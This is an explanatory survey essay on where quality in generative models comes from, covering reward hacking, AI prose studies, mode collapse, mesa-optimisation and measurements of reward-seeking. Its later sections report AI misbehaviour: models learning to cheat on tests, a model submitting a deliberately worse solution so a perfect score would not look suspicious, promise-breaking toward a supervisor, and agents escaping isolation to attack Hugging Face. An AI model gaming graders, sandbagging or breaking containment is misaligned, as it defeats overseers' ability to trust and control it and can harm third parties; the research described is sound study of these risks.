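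Some proposed remedies change the reward model. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) makes it more robust, so that there are fewer ways to raise the score without improving the picture. Other remedies change the penalty for moving away from the original model. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) compares ways to measure that distance, a choice that developers usually leave at its default. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out that any such penalty ties the new model to one that developers are trying to improve on. Their method adapts the penalty instead of applying it uniformly, and also encourages variety. They report less reward hacking and more varied pictures without slower learning.

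Researchers were still working on the loss of variety in September 2026, when *ReNFT* (2026) proposed another fix. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) compares pictures from two training methods that reached similar reward scores. One method's pictures remained varied and matched their prompts, while the other's had lost much of their variety and meaning, so developers cannot distinguish the two outcomes by reward alone.

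## What happens to prose, where no program can check quality

No program can measure whether a story is good the way an object detector can count the giraffes in a picture. Developers who want a reward for prose have to get it from readers, or from a model that predicts what readers will like. Researchers have tried such rewards, and they have also tried training on better books without a reward.

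### Training on an author's complete works

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compares language models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The task was to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Writers and models got the same instructions: 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same comparison with a smaller group of general readers and adds interviews with the writers.

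In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the instructions alone. In the other, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each, and trained each copy to produce the original passages from the descriptions. They excluded the passages the contest was based on from the training data.

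Judges then compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers acted as the expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 people recruited online acted as lay judges. The table gives the share of pairs in which most of the judges preferred the AI passage:

| Question | Model | Experts | Lay judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 17.3% | 56.0% |
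| | Fine-tuned | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | 28.0% | 47.3% |
| | Fine-tuned | 81.1% | 80.0% |

In a study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, experts thought the human passage better written in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but they favoured the AI passages after fine-tuning. The 516 general readers already leaned towards the AI passages before any fine-tuning. Majority votes slightly overstate the experts' preference after fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that a single expert picks the fine-tuned passage 58% of the time and a single general reader 70%.

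The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay judges praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One of them asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", though Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's point of view, the images and the syntax, and marked passages down for explaining too much.

This fine-tuning is likelihood training on better data, with no reward for good output, so the result fits the view that a generator reproduces the quality of its data. It doesn't show a model surpassing its sources, who were prize-winning authors. The researchers compared the AI passages with younger writers' imitations of those authors, but never with the originals, which judges might have recognised.

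The prompted condition is harder to reconcile with the view that a model matches the quality its context implies. Twenty passages by a Nobel laureate are about as strong a sign of good writing as a context can contain, yet experts strongly disliked the output. However, all three models had already been trained as assistants, and they were given the passages as examples inside a request. A base model given the same passages as part of an ordinary document might have continued with writing of similar quality, but the study didn't include one.

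Post-training probably accounts for much of the gap. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Cliché density explained about 16% of the link between a passage's detectability and experts' dislike of it before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards. How much an author had published made no visible difference. This result resembles that of Meta's Emu, which needed only a hundred good pictures, and suggests that GPT-4o could already write this way but needed to be moved off its default style.

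The result covers only 450-word passages, which leave no room for a plot to go wrong. The instructions also specified who was in the scene and what happened, so the models did not have to invent characters or events. Each of the 30 fine-tuned models wrote only one passage, and the prompted condition used different models and 20 additional authors. The change in authors can't explain the reversal by itself, because both kinds of readers combined chose the AI passage more often after fine-tuning for 24 of the 30 authors.

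### Tricks that work at first sight

In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, a May 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander considered why an assistant that has read so much good prose would write clichés. The blogger nostalgebraist had read fiction by DeepSeek's R1 and an experimental OpenAI model and found it full of "eyeball kicks", flashy phrases that catch a reader's attention. Many of these phrases join something abstract to something you could touch. In one story, a boy's laughter spills from a broken jar and lies on the floor "like liquid amber, thick and slow".

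Alexander argues that a model rewarded for impressing untrained raters learns a few easy tricks that work on them, then uses those tricks everywhere. One such trick is harmless, but one every three sentences is unbearable. Alexander defines bad taste in general as the overuse of easy tricks that nearly everyone likes at first.

The formula for reward training with a penalty shows how a mild preference can turn into overuse. Suppose 10% of a model's stories contain a certain device, and raters prefer a story with it to an equally good story without it 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly scores stories with the device about 0.4 points higher. With the penalty weight β at 0.1, training makes stories with the device about 58 times as likely relative to the others, so the device appears in more than 86% of the model's stories. The raters weren't wrong about any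 single pair, but nobody asked them how often the device should appear across many stories.

Another DeepSeek model made the preference judgements behind R1, so Alexander's assumption that people with little training rated the output of both models looks doubtful. The argument about overuse works just as well if the easily impressed judge was a model.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, lists several causes of mediocre AI prose in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. Style competes with helpfulness, honesty and other aims during preference training, and it is the hardest of them to measure. Good prose takes longer to read, but companies often pay raters by the item. Models also learn raters' preference for length and flattery, and developers train them to avoid the strong opinions that good essays tend to have.

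Lambert also thinks that aiming at an average user removes quirks. Suppose half of all readers would give a dry, sarcastic answer 2 points and the other half −2, while everyone would give a bland answer 0.5. The bland answer has the higher average, 0.5 against 0, even though no one rates it highly. These are an insider's judgements and Lambert doesn't test them, but they agree with the contest on one point. He thinks that chatbots acquire their style almost entirely in post-training, and that base models can write very well, but not reliably.

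### Where the variety goes

Researchers have measured the sameness of models' writing more precisely than its poor quality. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-14B by asking each the same 200 questions ten times and grouping answers with similar wording. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the post-trained model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the post-trained model. The questions were factual, so users may want the same answer every time. Sameness is a defect in fiction, however, and *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites work by West and Potts in which base models beat their post-trained versions at creative writing and other tasks that call for unpredictable output.

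Studies disagree about which stage of post-training reduces variety. One study cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) examined two families of open models, OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, and found that their answers to open-ended prompts were already very alike after supervised fine-tuning. Even the base models converged under some prompts. According to *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), other work finds that the stage depends on the data and the order of training.

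That last answer is the most plausible, because likelihood training also copies how varied its examples are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can bring a model's variety closer to that of its target, whether the model starts out too varied or not varied enough. If the demonstrations all sound alike, the model will too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced one pattern in AI fiction, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The model did inherit the pattern from its training data, but from a small set of texts that the developers added late.

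Preference training also narrows output because annotators tend to favour answers that are likely under a base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Rewarding likely text sharpens a model's output, as it did when Talwar and colleagues trained models towards the power distribution. Measuring preferences more carefully wouldn't fix this because, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out, even a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the bias in people's choices.

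Raising the temperature does little to undo the narrowing. If a model gives one opening 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 2 only brings the first down to 91%. The note *mode collapse*, on the writer Gwern's website, calls the setting useless after this kind of training, and *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that higher temperatures add incoherence more than novelty. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists remedies that act earlier. Some involve asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, and others give rare good answers extra weight in training.

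More variety may not mean better prose. Every's *I Tried the AI Model Built to Fix AI Writing* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of a new model built to make AI writing less uniform. The reviewer found the output less predictable but not necessarily better. This is consistent with research cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which found that quality falls at both very high and very low likelihood.

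### Building a reward for writing

If ordinary preference data reward the wrong things, better data might fix that. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) starts from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by professional writers, and trains reward models to score the edited version above the draft. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses votes on pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 100,000 pairs, collected partly from readership figures and partly by having a model rewrite human stories to make them worse. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba, 2026) begins with over 4,000 pairs judged by screenwriters and trains a model to reason in words before it picks the better text.

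| Reward model | Picks the preferred text | Best general-purpose model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu | 74% | 64% | 50% |
| Fein and colleagues | 78% | 73% | 50% |
| Xia and colleagues | 75% | 66% | 25% |
| Li and colleagues | 68% | 62% | 50% |

Each team used its own test, so the rows can't be ranked against one another. The edit-based reward model's 74% is also inflated by one of the five collections it averages, where the preferred text is always written by a human and the other by an AI. The model scored 99.8% on that collection, but a plain AI detector scored 100%. Its average on the other four is 68%. When GPT-4o judged the same human and AI texts, it picked the human one 7.5% of the time.

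These reward models mostly fail on one another's tests. The Reddit-trained model scored between 47% and 54% on four of the five collections, where guessing gives 50%. On the test by Xia and colleagues, the edit-based model picked the preferred story out of four 24% of the time, where guessing gives 25%. Some of its disagreement with that test may be a good sign, because four language models chose most of the winners and people then checked them. But when both passages were by human writers, the Reddit-trained model agreed with expert judges 67% of the time, as often as the edit-based model did. So Reddit users' votes contain some information about what experts recognise as quality, but it is lost when the texts come from an AI.

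Reward models have had mixed success at picking the prose that people prefer. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts and had nine professional writers rank the edit their reward model scored highest, a random edit and the draft. The highest-scoring edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the draft 2.26, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72% when its scores differed by more than a point. Fein and colleagues found weaker agreement. They generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and showed readers the stories their model scored highest and lowest. Readers preferred the highest-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. Either the reward model's judgment doesn't carry over to AI stories, or the 64 stories were so similar that readers had little reason to prefer one.

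Li and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to a 72-billion-parameter model that had been trained on a great deal of fiction. They first fine-tuned it on about 5,000 excerpts from published novels, then trained it with GRPO against their reward model. Annotators preferred the resulting model's stories in 72.4% of comparisons with the fine-tuned version, and the fine-tuned version's in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 59.1% and 25.4%. A reward model that is right two times in three was evidently good enough to improve on imitating published novels, at least for these annotators. The researchers also repeated the training with a conventional reward model, which had agreed with the screenwriters only 54% of the time. People preferred stories from the model trained with the more accurate reward model in 62.7% of comparisons. All these figures compare one story with another,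 so they can't show whether the new model writes the same story every time.

### Hard to check, or a matter of taste?

A common explanation for why AI prose has improved so little is that training has nothing to check it against. Lambert makes this argument in a later Interconnects essay, *I wrote an AI textbook* (2026), after finishing a book on post-training with AI help. Lambert writes that models had become superhuman at mathematics and code while their prose had hardly improved, and that some of the models best known for writing, such as GPT-4.5, were already old. Models could get a sentence right, but whole chapters were muddled and contained odd conceptual mistakes. Lambert says that errors used to accumulate in the same way in code and mathematics until verifiable rewards reduced them.

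This is one expert's experience, but it concerns technical writing, where taste matters less than in fiction and readers would probably agree when a chapter is badly organised. The same models were good at reading. GPT 5.5 Pro found small errors scattered through a manuscript of more than 200 pages, and Claude was a useful editor. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* finds a similar gap between writing and judging. Post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Lambert also suspects that models put little effort into writing. When asked for a great poem about a goldfish, Claude Fable 5 made a minimal plan and wrote the poem straight out.

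The rival explanation is that people disagree about what good prose is, so there is no single target to train towards. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) analysed the verdicts of 101 annotators on 1,471 stories and found two kinds of reader. Most non-experts cared about readability and rich wording, while most experts cared about how a theme develops and how the rhetoric varies. In the contest with trained writers, lay judges did not rate AI prose as worse, even before fine-tuning. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon mention a blind quiz in The New York Times in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The view that AI writing lags therefore rests mostly on the experts' standard.

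Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, though, because experts agree with one another fairly well. The usual measure, kappa, is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On writing quality, the experts' kappa was 0.41 for the prompted passages and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, against roughly 0.1 for general readers. If choices split evenly, those values mean two experts agree about 70% and 84% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. OpenAI's contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, which was enough to train InstructGPT, so a developer who chose to please experts would have a usable signal.

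Using experts to judge prose during training would be expensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid experts $75 for ten comparisons. DeepSeek's R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers in training, so having an expert judge each one once at that rate would cost about $40 million, whereas a program can mark mathematics answers for almost nothing. The obstacle to checking prose is mostly that each check costs several dollars. Developers can use a reward model as a cheaper substitute, but those built so far agree with professional writers only about two times in three, and a model optimised hard against one learns to exploit its mistakes.

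For short passages, neither explanation seems necessary. Fine-tuning on an author's books needed no checks, cost a median of $81 per author, and produced prose that experts preferred to the work of trained writers. If assistants write worse than that by default, the most likely reason is that their developers optimised for something else. Lambert notes that there is little money in literary prose, and that OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5, which wrote slightly better than its rivals, because it was slow and uneconomic. We can't conclude the same about books, because nobody in these studies fine-tuned a model to write a coherent novel. An expert would also need days, not minutes, to judge which of two novels was better.

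## Whether the trained system itself aims at quality

When developers reward a model for writing correct programs, it writes more of them, but that doesn't mean it is trying to write correct programs, or trying to do anything at all. The difference would show in cases the tests don't cover, where a system that aims at correct code should still write it, while one that has only learned to pass tests may not.

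### The process and its product

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 that people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the training with what it produced. He compared the model to the human brain. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, and according to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by constantly predicting what the senses will report next. But someone doing a sum is thinking about the arithmetic, not about reproduction or predicting what they will sense.

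Alexander's example of a model's internal workings is a study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is literally next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic found that the network represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along a helical curve in six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training for prediction produced this mechanism, though the loss did not specify it.

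The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for a result need not produce something that pursues it. Alexander mentions monks who swear celibacy using brains that evolved to promote reproduction. The comparison counts equally against the opposite slogan, "optimised for quality", because that also describes a training process.

The comparison is loose in other respects. Alexander concedes that the simple version mixes up two levels, since evolution corresponds to the companies that design a model, and the brain's predictive learning corresponds to next-token training. *Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that people are born with very few goals and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. Childhood may therefore be a better comparison than evolution. People also keep learning as they act, which a model doesn't do once its training has ended.

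Another difference is that training scores a base model directly on its output, so "predictor" describes what the model does, though not how it does it. After reinforcement learning, the word no longer describes even what the model does.

### Learned objectives

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished what people have optimised a system to do from what the system itself optimises for, if anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The chess program Stockfish fits this definition by design. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

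A neural network could learn to search for outputs that score well on an internal objective. There would then be two objectives, the base objective used in training and the mesa-objective inside the network. Nobody writes down the mesa-objective, because training keeps whatever objective happened to produce good results.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. A network that seeks doors and one that seeks red things therefore earn the same reward, and their behavior differs only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. Code has the same ambiguity. If every program that passed the tests in training was also correct, a network that seeks correct programs would earn the same reward as one that seeks programs that pass.

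Observed behaviour cannot settle whether a system has an inner objective, because one can describe any object as maximising something, even if only the objective of behaving exactly as it does. Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration, but call it only an "evocative analogy". They point out that most organisms, such as plants, follow heuristics that evolution selected and aren't trying to achieve anything. A model that writes good code could likewise be following heuristics that training selected, without aiming at good code.

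### Reward as a shaping force

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, another AI-safety researcher, disputed the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. In the algorithms Turner had in mind, as in the one that trained DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reward only determines how the parameters change. The network never receives the reward as an input, so it can get high reward without representing reward anywhere.

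Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If none of those computations concerned the button, the press does not create an interest in buttons. Selecting for reward selects equally for everything that reliably goes with it, including tidy rooms.

Turner defines a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Turner expected trained systems to acquire mainly other aims, tied to the activities that reward had reinforced. Hubinger and colleagues also deny that training a system on an objective makes that objective the system's own, but they worry most about a network that searches hard for ways to achieve the wrong objective.

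The essay covers one family of algorithms, which includes those most used on language models. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is most plausible for systems built to plan ahead using estimates of future reward.

Turner acknowledged in a note added in 2025 that language models create a different problem for the argument. A robot trained from scratch has no thoughts about reward to reinforce, but a language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and cheating when reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons that a grader will probably check for a certain feature, and the resulting answer scores well, training strengthens that reasoning along with everything else that led to the answer. By Turner's own account of how reward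 works, a model could therefore learn to seek high scores, though experiments are needed to find out whether models do.

### A character that tries to do well

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic build on "Simulators" and similar essays to propose that the aims belong to a character the model portrays. To predict a story in which David wants the same promotion as Linda, a model has to represent David's ambition. In their view, likelihood training teaches a model to portray many such characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Trying to do good work is then one of the Assistant's traits, as ambition is one of David's.

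The selection resembles the earlier calculation that inferred a careful or careless programmer from a piece of code, except that the evidence now comes from training examples and its effect lasts. In the simplest version, a training example with input x and response y changes the weight of each possible character a as follows:

new weight of a ∝ old weight of a × p(y | x, a)

Suppose a diligent assistant and a slapdash one start with equal weights, and the diligent one is three times as likely to admit that a file is missing. Five independent examples of such an admission then favour the diligent assistant by 3⁵, or 243, to 1. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is probably too strong, because post-training also teaches new things.

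The best evidence that training changes a model's picture of who is writing comes from training with unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code that users had requested, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on essentially the same code did not have this effect when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This difference makes sense if training changes the model's picture of the writer, since sabotage suggests malice and following a request does not. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

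*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a more direct test with stories whose characters behave differently in response to a trigger. After training on the stories, the model's assistant behaved more like whichever character resembled an assistant. This also happened when the trigger came in the first message, though less often than in longer conversations.

Studies of networks' internal activity offer similar evidence. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that grows stronger after training on harmful examples. Researchers could increase or reduce the model's bad behaviour by adjusting this pattern, which also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that emotional content was equally detectable in the activity of base models and their post-trained versions. That result supports only part of the theory, because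 it shows that a representation came from pretraining but not that a character governs what the model does. Marks and colleagues also warn that current methods may be better at finding inherited representations than new ones.

Some model behaviour doesn't seem like that of any character. Models have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct. Some near-gibberish strings can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network's limited ability to portray the Assistant, just as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water might give a scientist in a novel the wrong figure. This explanation is reasonable in each case, but a theory is hard to refute if it attributes humanlike behaviour to the character and all other behaviour to a poor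 portrayal of it.

### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network is like an alien creature, which online writers call a shoggoth, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off.

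An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism switches between characters. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then mislead users even though neither character lies.

One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. A user said they would give the Assistant one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. When heads led to a pleasant probability problem and tails to a request for help with mass poisoning, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, it favoured the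 outcome that led to its preferred task, whereas its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

The post-trained model is therefore no longer a neutral predictor. The result doesn't show whether the Assistant's traits are leaking into other text or the network has acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues note that networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning play chess and Go extremely well with no human characters to draw on. Reinforcement learning can evidently create goal-directed behaviour on its own, so the Assistant character may explain less of a model's behaviour as developers use more reinforcement learning.

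Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested what happens when reward conflicts with a model's trained character. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a written constitution with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. They then applied reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured cheating on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's cheating rate from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, and the models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat.

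Some of the character survived. Khursheed and colleagues found that the character-trained models still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike the coding environments, such as a thank-you note graded by counting certain words. In a separate experiment, they rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. By the end, 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the original model. The character seems to have changed how the models justified the rewarded behaviour more than whether they engaged in it.

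### Signs of aiming at the score

A model that cheats on a test may have learned one narrow trick, or it may be acting on a belief about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the automatic grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. The documents never described how an AI behaves, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. If each copy follows the preference its documents attributed to the grader, its belief about the grader is driving its behaviour.

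The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, though it often failed for the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, from a run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences grew during training. When the documents put users, leadership and European law in conflict, the results changed comparatively little.

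In a further test, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
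| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the company's leaders demanded honesty made little difference. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly ended the promise-breaking. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. Their evidence about change over time comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have had side effects. The models also lacked the safety training that a released product gets.

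Højmark and colleagues also collect cases from other systems. A version of Claude Mythos that had gained access to the correct answers submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". It was taking the grader into account, but not simply maximising its score. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal activity that represented the grader, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a model's written reasoning because it shows that the representation had a causal effect on behaviour.

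The largest published case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and how training produced them.

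*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, then examined the agents' written reasoning. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60% were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other attempts. An AI system classified the agents' aims, and the researchers had no time to check its classifications closely.

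Many of the agents had impossible tasks and soon worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving them. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. There was no such check, so submitting would have earned full marks, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected. Pursuit of the score, guided by a mistaken belief about the scorer, explains this better than a fixed habit of cheating.

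Other details don't fit a system that aims only at its own score. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked or gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others, and some of these agents described this as altruistic. Because so many tasks were impossible, the incident can't show what the agents would have done if honest work could have earned the same mark. Højmark and colleagues' coding-style tests are more informative on that point, since either style allows a correct program.

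### Telling the possibilities apart

A system that aims at good output, one that aims at a high score, and one that imitates a careful worker will usually produce the same output. Their outputs should differ when researchers use a score that doesn't match quality, or change the context so that it implies a different kind of worker.

| Change to the task | Aims at good output | Aims at a high score | Imitates a careful worker |
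|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards something the user does not want | Serves the user | Serves the grader | Does what such a worker would do, usually serving the user |
| The system believes that nobody will score the work | Keeps up the quality | Makes less effort | Keeps up the quality |
| The work has a flaw that the tests cannot detect | Repairs it | Leaves it | Repairs it if such a worker would notice |
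| The context implies a careless worker, but the request is the same | Keeps up the quality | Keeps up the score | Does worse work |
| An unfamiliar method gives a better result | Uses it | Uses it if it scores better | Tends to keep to the usual method |

The first and third possibilities are the hardest to separate, because a careful worker also wants good output. The fourth test is the most useful for telling them apart. Codex behaved like an imitator when its prompt contained buggy examples, but models trained heavily on checkable rewards may not behave this way.

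Researchers also have to keep the system from recognising the test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote what the user wanted. A system that aims for a high score would do the same if it believed the test rewarded loyalty to users, so they changed the models' beliefs through training instead. A more capable model might notice that too.

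The answer may also vary with the kind of work, even for a single model. The model might rely on habits of pleasing people in conversation, but on guesses about the grader in programming, where it was trained with automatic tests. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and their results for code don't establish what the same model does when someone asks it for a story.

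## What each source of quality means for errors and reliability

A model that reproduces the quality of its data also reproduces the mistakes in it. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models predict their training text better, which can make them more likely to repeat misconceptions that are common in it.

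Later training has reduced errors of this kind. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which post-training made models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Alber and colleagues, who replaced 0.001% of a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models repeated more medical errors than models trained on the original corpus, but scored as well on the usual medical tests.

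### Errors that nobody wrote

In May 2025, Adam Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, and probably nobody had ever written that it was any of those three dates. A model can therefore be less accurate than every text it learned from.

Kalai and colleagues explain this by comparing two tasks, producing a true statement and recognising one. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and let V be the valid ones and E the errors. Write p(x) for how often statement x occurs in the text that the model is meant to match, which is assumed to contain no errors, and q(x) for the probability that the model gives it. Now set a quiz in which half the statements come from p and half are errors picked at random, and the task is to say which are valid. Any generator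 can take this quiz if we count a statement as accepted whenever q(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If it misjudges a share m of the quiz, then

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those statements in the data.

The proof covers false statements that the model accepts and true ones that it rejects. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. If the model accepts a false statement, it generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, so the statement adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to m.

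Suppose the true statements the model rejects make up a share s of the data, and so s/2 of the quiz. The model must assign rejected statements a total probability of at least s − δ. Each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the true ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest, at least s − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

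Take a person whose birthday the training sample happens to omit. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the text that the model is meant to match always gives the right date, three models compare as follows:

| Model | Quiz misjudged | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives all 365 dates equal probability | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
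| Always says "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | none | 0% |
| Copies the distribution perfectly | 0% | 0 | none | 0% |

The perfect copy is an exception because it gives the right date all the probability, so it makes no mistakes on the quiz. But nobody can build it from a sample that lacks the date, and a corpus that included practically every such fact would be impossibly big. The model that always says "I don't know" is an exception because it is badly calibrated. Likelihood training discourages poor calibration because, whenever δ is above zero, rescaling the probabilities of the accepted statements would lower the loss.

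For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of training facts that appear only once. As in the experiment with new materials, this share indicates how much the data left out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The errors come from birthdays that never appeared in the data, since the model may have memorised those that appeared once.

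The exact theorem subtracts some small terms from the 20%, including one that shrinks as the number of training examples, N, grows:

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

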